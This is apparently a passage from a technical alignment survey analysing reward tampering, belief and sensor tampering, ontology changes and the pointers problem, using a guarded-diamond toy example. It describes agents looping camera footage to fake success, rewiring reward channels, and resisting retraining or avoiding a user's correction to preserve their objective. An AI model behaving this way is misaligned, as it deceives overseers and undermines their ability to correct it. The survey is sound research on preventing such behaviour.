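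A small dependence on the sensors is tolerable. Everitt and Hutter prove that if self-delusion can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the value of an action by at most ε. Looping would be worth at most 0.5 + ε, and guarding, which keeps the camera working, would still be worth 0.9, so the agent guards as long as ε is below 0.4. If guarding kept the diamond safe only 60% of the time, the limit would be 0.1.

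An agent that plans with beliefs still has a reason to tamper if it is planning for the reward it receives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a POMDP planner that can rewire its reward channel to deliver more than any genuine reward. The planner prefers to rewire the channel whatever it believes about the world, and the proof also works with histories in place of beliefs.

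### Predicted states and later beliefs

A planner considering whether to loop the camera can use its inferences about the world in two ways. It can predict whether the diamond will be there and score that prediction, or it can predict what it will believe after looping the camera and score that belief.

An earlier version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues describes the planner that scores predicted states. It simulates possible futures just as an observation-based planner does, but adds up the rewards of the simulated states instead of the simulated observations. To build an agent with an incentive to tamper with its beliefs, they note, one would have to replace the simulated states with the agent's simulated future "mental states". For a single step, the two scores are:

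Predicted state: Σ*_s* P(*s* | *h*, *a*) *u*(*s*)

Later belief: Σ*_o* P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × Σ*_s* P(*s* | *h*, *a*, *o*) *u*(*s*)

The inner sum in the second formula is the score the agent will compute after seeing observation *o*. The outer sum averages this score over the observations it might see. The two formulas give the same number for an exact Bayesian that remembers its actions. This is because multiplying P(*o* | *h*, *a*) by P(*s* | *h*, *a*, *o*) gives the joint probability of *s* and *o*, and summing that over *o* gives P(*s* | *h*, *a*).

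In the diamond example, after guarding, the agent is certain in 90% of cases that the diamond is present and certain in the rest that it is absent, so the probability it assigns to the diamond being present averages 0.9. After looping, that probability is always 0.5. These averages equal the probabilities that the agent assigned before it saw anything.

An exact Bayesian can expect its beliefs to change, but not in a direction it has chosen. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk is evidence that there is milk, but deciding to look is not. Self-delusion would be like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes, which wouldn't convince anyone who remembers holding up the picture.

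The equality requires the agent to use the same probabilities to predict an observation and to interpret it afterwards. Hibbard's 2012 equations leave some doubt about whether it does, because a later history could change the model the agent uses to interpret that history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) removes the doubt by fixing the model at a particular time and using it to evaluate all later histories. The book compares such an agent to a person holding a syringe of an addictive drug. The person foresees neglecting health, family and work as an addict, and declines the drug because those things matter to them now.

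### A belief module that sees only the image

The two designs behave differently when one part of a system plans and another part forms the beliefs that determine the score. Suppose the planner has the correct model of the diamond, but its score comes from a separate module that estimates from each image the probability that the diamond is present. The module doesn't receive the agent's actions as input. Its prior probabilities are 0.9 that the diamond is present and, independently, 0.01 that the camera is looped.

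Under these assumptions, a diamond image can arise in two ways. The diamond may be present, which has probability 0.9 and produces the image whether or not the camera is looped. Or the diamond may be gone and the camera looped, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. After a diamond image the module therefore reports

P(present | diamond image) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999

An empty pedestal can appear only if the diamond is gone, so the module then reports 0.

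After looping, every image shows the diamond and the module always reports about 0.999. After guarding, it reports 0.999 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of about 0.899.

| | Guard | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the diamond is present | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Average later belief of an exact Bayesian that remembers its action | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Average later belief of a module that sees only the image | 0.899 | 0.999 |

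A planner that maximises the module's report will loop the camera, even though its own model gives the diamond only an even chance of staying safe if it does. The module's assumptions would be nearly right for an agent that always guards the diamond, but they fail here because the planner controls how often the camera is looped.

Lowering the probability that the module reports after a diamond image doesn't remove the incentive to loop the feed. If the module reports some probability *x* after a diamond image and 0 after an empty one, looping is worth *x* and guarding is worth 0.9*x*, so looping is better for any *x* above 0. The module needs information about the agent's actions or some other evidence that the feed is looped. Suppose it detects a looped feed with probability *d*, reports 0.5 when it does, and never raises a false alarm. Looping is then worth about 0.999 − 0.499*d*, so guarding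 is better once *d* exceeds about 0.2.

The same mismatch can affect an agent's beliefs about its goal. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that learns what its designers want from the rewards it receives. It assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to a loss being worth 1, so it expects losing to be worth −1/3, less than a neutral position, which is worth 0 under both hypotheses. But the agent can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. It predicts the reward using its knowledge that the sensor is jammed, yet still interprets that reward as honest evidence, so it becomes certain that losing is good and gives the plan a value of 1.

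Their remedy is to allow an action only if the reward the agent predicts from it matches the reward the agent would expect from its beliefs about the goal. Jamming the sensor at 1 fails this test, since the agent is certain it will receive a reward of 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves it. They prove that the restricted agent values actions by its current beliefs about the goal and gains nothing by shifting those beliefs. In their simulation, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

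The proof covers an agent that acts once, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how closely the two sets of probabilities must agree. In the diamond example, a similar test would forbid looping, because the planner assigns probability 1 to a diamond image and the module assigns 0.901. But the planner assigns 0.9 to a diamond image under guarding, so requiring exact agreement would forbid guarding too.

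### When rewards on beliefs work

Everitt and colleagues study rewards defined over beliefs in a more general setting, where the belief state may be a probability distribution or just the internal state of a neural network that predicts observations. The reward function takes the belief state as its input, so observations affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs about the world.

According to their Claim 9, an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future predictive models if it evaluates the future with its present model and assumes that it will keep acting on that model. The claim assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is "private", meaning that the model and the beliefs it produces affect the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that expects a different model to guide its later actions may want to preserve the one it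 has.

Claim 9 is about the predictive model. Everitt and colleagues add that for this model to solve the problem of tampering with the reward function's inputs, the reward function must also be able to tell from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. That is harder than it sounds, because the agent represents its sensors along with the rest of the world. A model of the guarded diamond has to represent both what the next image will show and whether the diamond is there. The two agree as long as the camera works, so a reward function that developers fit to those cases could depend on either one. If it depends on the image, the agent has a reason to loop the camera footage even though its beliefs about the diamond are accurate.

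The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information, and they can't contain anything the agent couldn't infer from its history. Training a model only to predict observations doesn't reward it for representing progress on the task unless some possible observation would reveal that progress.

The diamond example fails this condition if the agent can only watch. Like a PSR, a network that predicts every image perfectly can have the same internal state after looping as after guarding and seeing the diamond, and any reward on that state would then be the same in both cases. If the agent can also inspect the pedestal, the network needs a different internal state for each case.

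The grid of rocks and diamonds that Everitt and colleagues use to illustrate tampering meets the condition. The agent begins with a clear view, and if it tries to add a fifth fake diamond to its four visible tiles, all the fakes disappear. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict what the agent will see after that.

A history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can, since beliefs are a summary of the history. The belief-based reward is more convenient because the summary is shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of which kind is easier to design or train to future experiments.

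### Scores that are not linear in the belief

Even for an exact Bayesian, scoring the later belief matches scoring the predicted state only if the score is linear in the belief, as an expected reward is. Designers may want a nonlinear score. For instance, Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function could give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which would encourage the agent to produce evidence. The table shows the average score per step under several rules, where *b* is the probability that the agent, after seeing the first image, correctly assigns to the diamond being present.

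| Score | Guard | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| *b*² | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 1 if *b* is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 if *b* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 1 |

The last rule rewards the agent whenever it believes the diamond is at least as likely to be there as not, which gives it a reason to loop the camera. After looping, its belief stays at 0.5 and it always gets the reward, whereas an agent that guards the diamond has a one in ten chance of learning that it is gone and getting nothing. The agent gains by avoiding evidence that the diamond is gone, even though none of its beliefs are false.

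A strict threshold can also make the agent reject an option that protects the diamond better but can't be observed. Suppose the agent could lock the diamond in an opaque safe, where it would survive with probability 0.94 but no camera could see it. The safe would be better for the owner than guarding, which keeps the diamond with probability only 0.90. But the rule that requires a belief of 0.95 scores the safe 0, so the agent leaves the diamond on its pedestal, where the camera can confirm that it is there.

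### Lost memories and wrong models

An agent might loop the camera and then erase its record of doing so. A planner that scores predicted states has no reason to erase the record, because that doesn't make the diamond any safer. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a causal diagram in the earlier version of their paper. Such an agent's future information affects its reward only through its later actions, so its only reason to change that information is to make it more useful.

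A planner that scores its later belief gains from erasing its record only if it will fill the gap with a false assumption. If it will assume that it guarded the diamond, it will take an image of the diamond as proof that the diamond is there, and erasing the record raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. If it knows that it is the kind of agent that loops the camera and erases the evidence, it will still assign a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being there, even without the memory.

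Wrong models affect both designs. Hibbard concedes in his book that errors in a model become errors in the utility computed from it. His example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. Planning can make such errors more harmful, because a search for the highest predicted score tends to select plans that the model overrates. In the earlier version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem from belief tampering and expect it to be less dangerous, since it will usually make the agent ineffective.

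Looping the camera may be an exception, because an agent that learns only from images could be wrong about the diamond and still predict every image correctly. For example, it could learn either of two models of this action. In the correct model, the action loops the camera and leaves the diamond with a 0.5 chance of survival. In a simpler model, the camera is always accurate and the action keeps the diamond safe. Both models assign probability 1 to every diamond image that follows.

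Hibbard's rule would select the simpler model. If the correct model needs 20 more bits to describe looped cameras, its initial weight is about a millionth of the simpler model's, and no number of images will change that ratio. The agent would then expect 1 point per step from looping and 0.9 from guarding. It would loop the camera, believing that this protects the diamond, even though its objective is defined over the diamond and not the image. In Hibbard's examples, the agent avoids this mistake because the hidden variable reappears when the agent stops overriding the sensor.

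Inspecting the pedestal would settle the question. After the camera is looped, half of all inspections would show a bare pedestal, which is impossible under the simpler model, so one such result would rule that model out. But an agent that already relies on the simpler model expects to learn nothing from inspecting a diamond it can see on camera. Hibbard's agents explore during a training phase before they switch to their final utility function. In the diamond example, that phase would have to include looping the camera and then inspecting the pedestal.

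## What happens to the objective when the agent's model of the world changes?

A change in the agent's model of the world can change what its objective rewards, even if nobody edits the objective. For example, an agent might learn that its camera can be made to replay old footage. Its model has improved, but its developers fitted the reward function to the old model. The variables the reward function uses may mean something else in the new model, or may no longer exist. An objective defined over observations avoids this problem only while the sensors, and whatever they respond to, stay the same.

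### The same belief in a different code

Everitt and colleagues give a minimal example. One predictive model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). Its successor represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The two models agree about the world, but a fixed reward function that reads the first number now encourages the opposite behaviour. This is representation drift, a change in how a system encodes the world that gives the same internal value a new meaning. It can result from tampering by the agent or from further training.

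Suppose the diamond agent's reward is the first number in its belief, which the original model uses for "present", and retraining then swaps the two numbers.

| | Guard | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the original code (present, gone) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Belief after retraining (gone, present) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Reward before retraining | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward after retraining | 0.1 | 0.5 |

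The agent guards the diamond before the retraining and loops the camera after it, although its beliefs about both actions have not changed. Everitt and colleagues call such reversals time-inconsistent. They describe an agent that pushes rocks into a goal area for several steps and then, after its reward changes, pushes them back out to make room for diamonds.

The owner's goal and the state of the world it refers to stay the same throughout. But an agent can pursue a state-based objective only through a model, so some part of the system has to identify what represents "present" in that model. Retraining can change the model so that this part no longer identifies it correctly.

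### Whether the agent resists the change

An agent can consider future changes to its model when it plans, or it can ignore them. Suppose the developers offer retraining that would raise the diamond's chance of surviving under guard from 0.9 to 0.95 but also swap the two numbers.

An agent that takes the change into account predicts that it would loop the camera after the retraining. Using its present model and reward function, it values that outcome at 0.5 and values refusing the retraining and guarding at 0.9, so it has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues argue in Claim 8 that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model if its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

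An agent that resists retraining keeps an inferior model. If it instead plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions, it has no reason to resist, but after the retraining it loops the camera footage and leaves the diamond unguarded.

The developers can avoid both outcomes by changing the reward function along with the model, so that it reads the second number instead of the first. Everitt and colleagues point out that this also preserves the objective. The first agent would then accept the retraining, because it would expect 0.95 instead of 0.9. This works only if the developers know that the numbers were swapped, which is easy to check with two numbers and much harder in a large neural network.

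Ignoring future changes is the better design when the change is a correction. In another version of the grid used by Everitt and colleagues, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and the user corrects it to favour diamonds if the agent walks past. An agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds, as intended. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let the user change it.

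Developers may make this choice without noticing when they choose a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent takes next, produce agents that take changes into account. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may produce agents that ignore them.

A third option is to build acceptance of changes into the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates through designated channels were guaranteed never to alter the goal. The agent that refuses retraining fails an analogous test, because it would have no reason to refuse if it knew that its reward would keep its present meaning.

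### Translating a goal between ontologies

Swapping two numbers leaves the set of states unchanged, but a larger change replaces the agent's ontology, the entities and variables its model uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

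De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. If *U* scores old states and *φ* is the translation, the new utility function is *U* ∘ *φ*. The translation can be uncertain, so *φ* gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. He wants *φ* to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have nearly the same structure, *φ* should match their states nearly one to one.

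He measures success by how well each model can simulate the other. This requires a second translation from old states to new ones, which he writes *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. For each action *x*, let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ contain the old and new models' transition probabilities, and let *A*₀ and *A*₁ contain their probabilities of each observation in each state. The method chooses *φ* and *φ*⁻¹ to minimise

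Σ*ₓ* *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σ*ₓ* *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. The first term translates a new state into the old model, takes the action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts. The second compares the two models' observations. The last two terms do the same in the other direction. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in both observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. His text describes the version above.)

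De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best result of ten runs was this *φ*:

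| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The translated ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right end, as we would expect.

The end cells are easy to match between the models because the agent can see them. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would then get about half the utility for standing in the middle, and it's unclear whether the person who set the goal would agree with that. The simulation is also rough in the middle. An agent that starts in the middle cell and moves right is certain to reach cell 4, but going through the old model and back gives cell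 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of 0.50.

The guarded diamond is a harder test of de Blanc's criterion. Suppose the agent's first model has only two states, "present" and "gone", and a camera that is always truthful. The owner's goal assigns 1 to the first state and 0 to the second. The agent then learns the four-state model with looped cameras. If the agent can only watch, the three states that show a diamond produce identical observations and never change, so the criterion can't distinguish them. The best translation maps all three to "present". Mapping "gone, looped" to "gone" would make the criterion infinite, because in the old model a missing diamond never produces an image of a diamond.

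The translated goal is therefore (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives the agent one point for each image of the diamond. This happens because de Blanc's method tries to preserve a state's role in predicting observations, and in the old model the role of "present" was to produce images of the diamond. The agent began with a goal about the diamond, but after learning something true about cameras, it has a reason to loop the footage from its own camera.

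Adding a term to the criterion for the result of inspecting the pedestal also helps here. "Gone, looped" then has to match both an image of the diamond and an inspection that finds it gone. Neither old state can produce both, so the translation has to divide "gone, looped" between them, and a missing diamond behind a looped camera earns part of a point. If it earned half a point, looping would be worth 0.75 and the agent would still guard.

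De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and is intractable for large ones, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter way to translate between models, a linear map that converts one model's features exactly into another's. Such a map lets a designer transfer any goal that is linear in those features, but the definition doesn't guarantee that one exists.

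### Learning the goal again from the original examples

Developers who taught an agent its goal through labelled examples may not need to translate that goal when the agent's model changes. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a system trained to produce as much diamond as possible. Its programmers label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model. The system then adopts a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no carbon atoms.

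If the system gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9999%, and every outcome under that model scores zero, then the model has no influence on its choices. Those choices depend entirely on the remaining one in a million, so the system keeps acting as though carbon atoms were fundamental. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an extreme version in which an agent can consider only worlds made of classical atoms. The agent would explain nuclear experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating them, and would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation.

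Soares suggests that when its model changes, the system could return to its training data, reinterpret the old examples in terms of the new model, and attach the labels to whatever now explains those examples. It already has methods for working out what caused its sensor readings, and it could use them to work out what the labels referred to. For instance, it might find that every example labelled as diamond contained nuclei with six protons, bonded in the right pattern. Soares regards this as promising but far from a usable method. He expects it to require a better theory of models with several levels, since people rarely think about objects as collections of atoms.

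A description can replace labelled examples, as it does in Hibbard's model-based utility functions. Arbital proposes rerunning the program that matches the description to the model whenever the model is updated.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the whole problem comes from writing goals directly into a particular ontology, which nobody would do for a realistic goal. The commenter argues that an agent that learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same learning mechanism after adopting a new theory of physics or, more likely, that its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust automatically. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, but considers ontological crises a strange way to approach it.

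This works well in the case of carbon atoms, where the examples still pick out the right thing under the new theory. But it assumes that the developers kept the original sensor data, not just a summary in terms of the old model. It also assumes that the examples distinguish between the goals the new model makes possible, and in the diamond example they may not.

Suppose the developers labelled a thousand scenes as "present" or "gone", all with a working camera. Under the four-state model, both the owner's goal, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the goal of seeing the diamond, (1, 0, 1, 1), fit all these labels. These were a single goal in the old two-state model, so the developers had no reason to collect examples that would distinguish them. To do so now, the developers need at least one labelled scene in which the camera is looped and the diamond is gone, along with evidence, such as an inspection result,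 from which the new model can infer that state.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related doubt. If a small set of answers to factual questions were enough to determine a concept in any new model, and determining it required an understanding of human values, it is unclear where the information about those values would come from. One reply is that it would come from the assumption that the concept has a true boundary. In the diamond example, that assumption doesn't show whether the boundary depends on the diamond or on the image.

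Some cases have no answer in the original data because nobody had considered them. An example from Arbital is whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a model without neutrons cannot represent the difference. Any rule for reinterpreting "diamond" will either include carbon-14 or exclude it, so choosing the rule is partly a choice about what to value. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in its new model, which may raise the same problem.

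According to Arbital, ordinary improvements in representation will probably cause this problem well before new physics does. Some agents already revise their ontologies. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do. It builds up a list of objects, their types and relations, along with candidate goals and a program that computes reward. This agent is supposed to revise its view of the goal, because its task includes finding out what the environment rewards. The diamond's owner, by contrast, already has a goal and wants an agent to keep that goal each time it revises its ontology.

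### Variables that every good model determines

De Blanc and Soares try to repair a goal after the model has changed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask how to choose variables in advance so that any later model will still determine them. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, could be the same agent before and after an update. Both make the same predictions about two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with quite different latent variables.

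The theory uses two conditions. A latent variable *Λ* satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once we know its value:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = P(*X*₁ | *Λ*) P(*X*₂ | *Λ*)

A variable satisfies mediation between two parts of the data, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if we can learn nothing more about one part from the other once we know the variable's value. For example, if we know how a die is loaded, we learn nothing more about the next batch of rolls from the last one. The variable satisfies redundancy if we can work out its value from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to show the bicycle's colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

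They assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Their Theorem 2 states that Alice can then be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

For the first half, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so his variable must determine anything they have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because she can read it off either observable. For the second half, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his variable, because *X*₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if *X*₁ alone determines it. The same argument with *X*₂ completes the redundancy condition.

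Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motions in one chunk gives us almost no information about those in a distant chunk. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks. If de Blanc's agent adopts a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains how they are related, the new model's variables must still determine the temperature, even though atoms are no longer among its basic objects. The theorem guarantees that a translation from the new variables to temperature exists, but it doesn't provide one.

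The theorems allow for small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of remaining uncertainty. In their example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch of flips, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the first batch's majority. It follows that, given the coin's bias, at most about 0.12 bits remain. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

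A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires that both observables always share some feature and are independent given that feature. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases are usually approximate. Besides gases and dice, they mention systems in which one part of the state stays fixed while the rest is thoroughly mixed. They argue that people and neural networks appear to converge on many of the same concepts, which would make sense if natural latents were common, but they don't measure how common these latents are.

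Whether the diamond is present is an exact natural latent over two images if the camera always works, because either image reveals it. It is still very nearly a natural latent if the diamond is present with probability 0.9 and the camera is looped, independently of the diamond, with probability 0.01. A single image then determines whether the diamond is present to within about 0.011 bits, and the two images are independent, given whether it is present, to within 0.008 bits.

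These figures are averages over situations in which looping is rare. If the agent loops the camera every time, the images leave a full bit of uncertainty about the diamond. An approximate guarantee can therefore fail in the situations an agent has a reason to bring about. Only the image content remains an exact natural latent over the two images, since each image repeats the other. The diamond's presence is also an exact natural latent over two inspections, because every inspection reveals it.

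### Whether observations are a fixed vocabulary

De Blanc notes that an agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility function is defined only over its observations, because the set of possible observation sequences stays the same when the model changes. If the owner scores images of the diamond, the agent can learn about looped cameras, nuclei or quarks without changing the score of any image. De Blanc still finds this unsatisfactory, because observations are only a proxy for what the agent's builders want.

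The vocabulary also changes when the sensors change. De Blanc assumes they never do and leaves replaced sensors as an open problem. Suppose the owner installs a thermal camera. The old objective has no score for thermal images, so someone has to extend it. The owner could run both cameras at once and record which thermal image accompanies which ordinary one. But if the ordinary camera is showing looped footage of the diamond, every thermal image, including those of a bare pedestal, will be matched with an image of the diamond. A state-based objective needs no extension, because the agent only has to learn how the new camera's images depend on the state.

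The cause of a reading can also change while the sensor stays in place. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the probability of each observation given the state from changes in the starting state, the dynamics and the reward. In its test, an agent in a grid sees a small area around itself. The shift moves the contents of this view by one cell along each axis, and cells that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The target, obstacles and rewards stay the same, but the same view now corresponds to a different arrangement of the grid.

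In the diamond example, suppose the camera ages until a bare pedestal looks like a diamond 30% of the time. Guarding the diamond then earns 0.93 points per image, and leaving it unguarded, with an even chance that it survives, earns 0.65. The advantage of guarding has fallen from 0.4 to 0.28, although nobody has changed the objective or tampered with anything. Under the owner's state-based objective, the advantage is still 0.4.

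Objectives over the predictions of a PSR are also vulnerable to changes in the list of core tests. They score observable events, but in practice a designer attaches weights to positions in that list. Singh and colleagues note that the core set may not be unique. For example, if the diamond agent can inspect the pedestal, any three of these four tests can form the core set: see a diamond, see an empty pedestal, inspect and find the diamond, inspect and find it gone.

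When the first three tests are the core tests, the weights for the owner's goal are 0, 0 and 1. Suppose a new round of learning replaces the third test with the fourth. If the weights stay the same, the agent now earns a point when an inspection would find the diamond gone. Its expected score is 0.1 for guarding and 0.5 for looping, so it loops the camera. The correct weights for the new list are 1, 1 and −1, which restore the original values of 0.9 for guarding and 0.5 for looping.

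Learned PSRs often don't use the probabilities of individual tests as coordinates. In *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009) use transformed PSRs, whose state consists of weighted sums of test probabilities. Transformed PSRs are easier to learn, but the numbers in their state need not lie between 0 and 1. In *An Online Spectral Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Boots and Gordon (2011) state that we can multiply the predictive state by any invertible matrix *J*, adjust the update rule to match, and get a model with exactly the same predictions. We therefore cannot use the data to choose between these sets of coordinates.

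If the agent can only watch, for example, we could replace its two predictions with their sum and difference. The state after guarding then changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (1, 0.8), and the state after an image of the empty pedestal is (1, −1). Suppose the reward is linear with weights *η*, as in *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010). A reward for seeing the diamond has weights (1, 0) in the original coordinates, but in the new coordinates those weights give a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. To keep the original reward, we have to replace *η* with (*J*⁻¹)ᵀ*η*, where the superscript T means swapping rows and columns. The new weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the reward after guarding is again 0.9.

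The correction is simple for someone who knows *J*, but it may be needed often. Boots and Gordon's online algorithm revises its coordinates as new data arrive. Each revision can rotate the existing coordinates, and data unlike any seen before can add new ones. If the algorithm drops coordinates to keep the model small, it may lose information that matters later.

Designers can avoid tracking these changes by storing the objective as a named test, such as "inspect, find diamond", instead of a list of weights. An accurate linear PSR contains the weights for predicting any test, so designers can recalculate them after each revision. The objective then keeps its meaning as long as the agent can inspect the pedestal and inspecting it still reveals whether the diamond is there.

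## Which hidden states correspond to what people care about?

People care mostly about things they infer rather than sense, such as whether a diamond is safe or a friend is happy. An AI system can serve goals about these things only if some part of its model corresponds to them. Nobody yet has a general method for finding that part, and sometimes no such part exists.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person would much prefer a world without the genocide, but they don't notice it in the pictures, so they rank the two worlds about the same. If a few pictures show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, the person ranks those worlds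 low. The AI may then conclude that people want to keep mass graves out of the news.

The AI has learned what affects the person's estimate of a world, but the person cares about the world itself, including the parts they will never see. For instance, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and whether that hope comes true doesn't depend on whether they ever find out.

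People also value things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and some of these things may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and for whom believing that they are happy is not enough. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

To state the problem precisely, Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. The model has variables *X*, most of which the person never observes, and the person chooses the action *a* that maximises

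E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *u* is the person's utility function, and "do(*a*)" means that we average over what would follow if the person took action *a*. Suppose an AI has a different model, with variables *Y*. To pursue the person's goal, it needs a function *f* that converts its variables into the person's, so that it can compute *u*(*f*(*Y*)). The pointers problem is to say which *f* is correct, what makes it correct, and when no correct *f* exists. It is named for the way a variable in the person's model, such as "the diamond", seems to them to point to a real object. We need to know which object, if any, it points to.

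De Blanc's translation between an agent's old and new models has the same form, but it has direct access to both models. An AI can observe what a person does, and perhaps the person's brain, but it cannot read the person's model directly.

We can infer only part of *u* from a person's actions. Suppose someone's utility is *v*(*x*) + *w*(*y*), where *x* is the state of their household and *y* is the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. If none of the person's actions affects *y*, the expected value of *w*(*y*) is the same for every action, so it has no effect on their choices. They would act the same way if they cared nothing for the stranger or even wished the stranger harm. An AI that learned only from their choices could learn nothing about *w*, although its own actions might well affect the stranger.

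### Whose model should define the goal?

The AI could evaluate outcomes with the person's own model, in which the goal is at least well defined, but that model may be wrong. If the diamond's owner has never heard of looped footage and believes every image, an AI that uses the owner's model will loop the camera footage.

Wentworth considers asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model of the world, but real people can't trace all the consequences of an action and often predict them wrongly. Some actions may also involve things their model doesn't include. For example, someone who lived before modern science would have had no concept of genetic engineering, and so no opinion about a plan that relied on it.

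The AI's own model may predict far better than the person's, but the person's utility function may be undefined in it. If the AI describes the room as an arrangement of atoms, some function of the atoms presumably corresponds to "the diamond is on the pedestal", and the AI has to find it. But if the owner keeps the diamond because he believes it comforts the ghost of an ancestor, no arrangement of atoms corresponds to "the ancestor is comforted".

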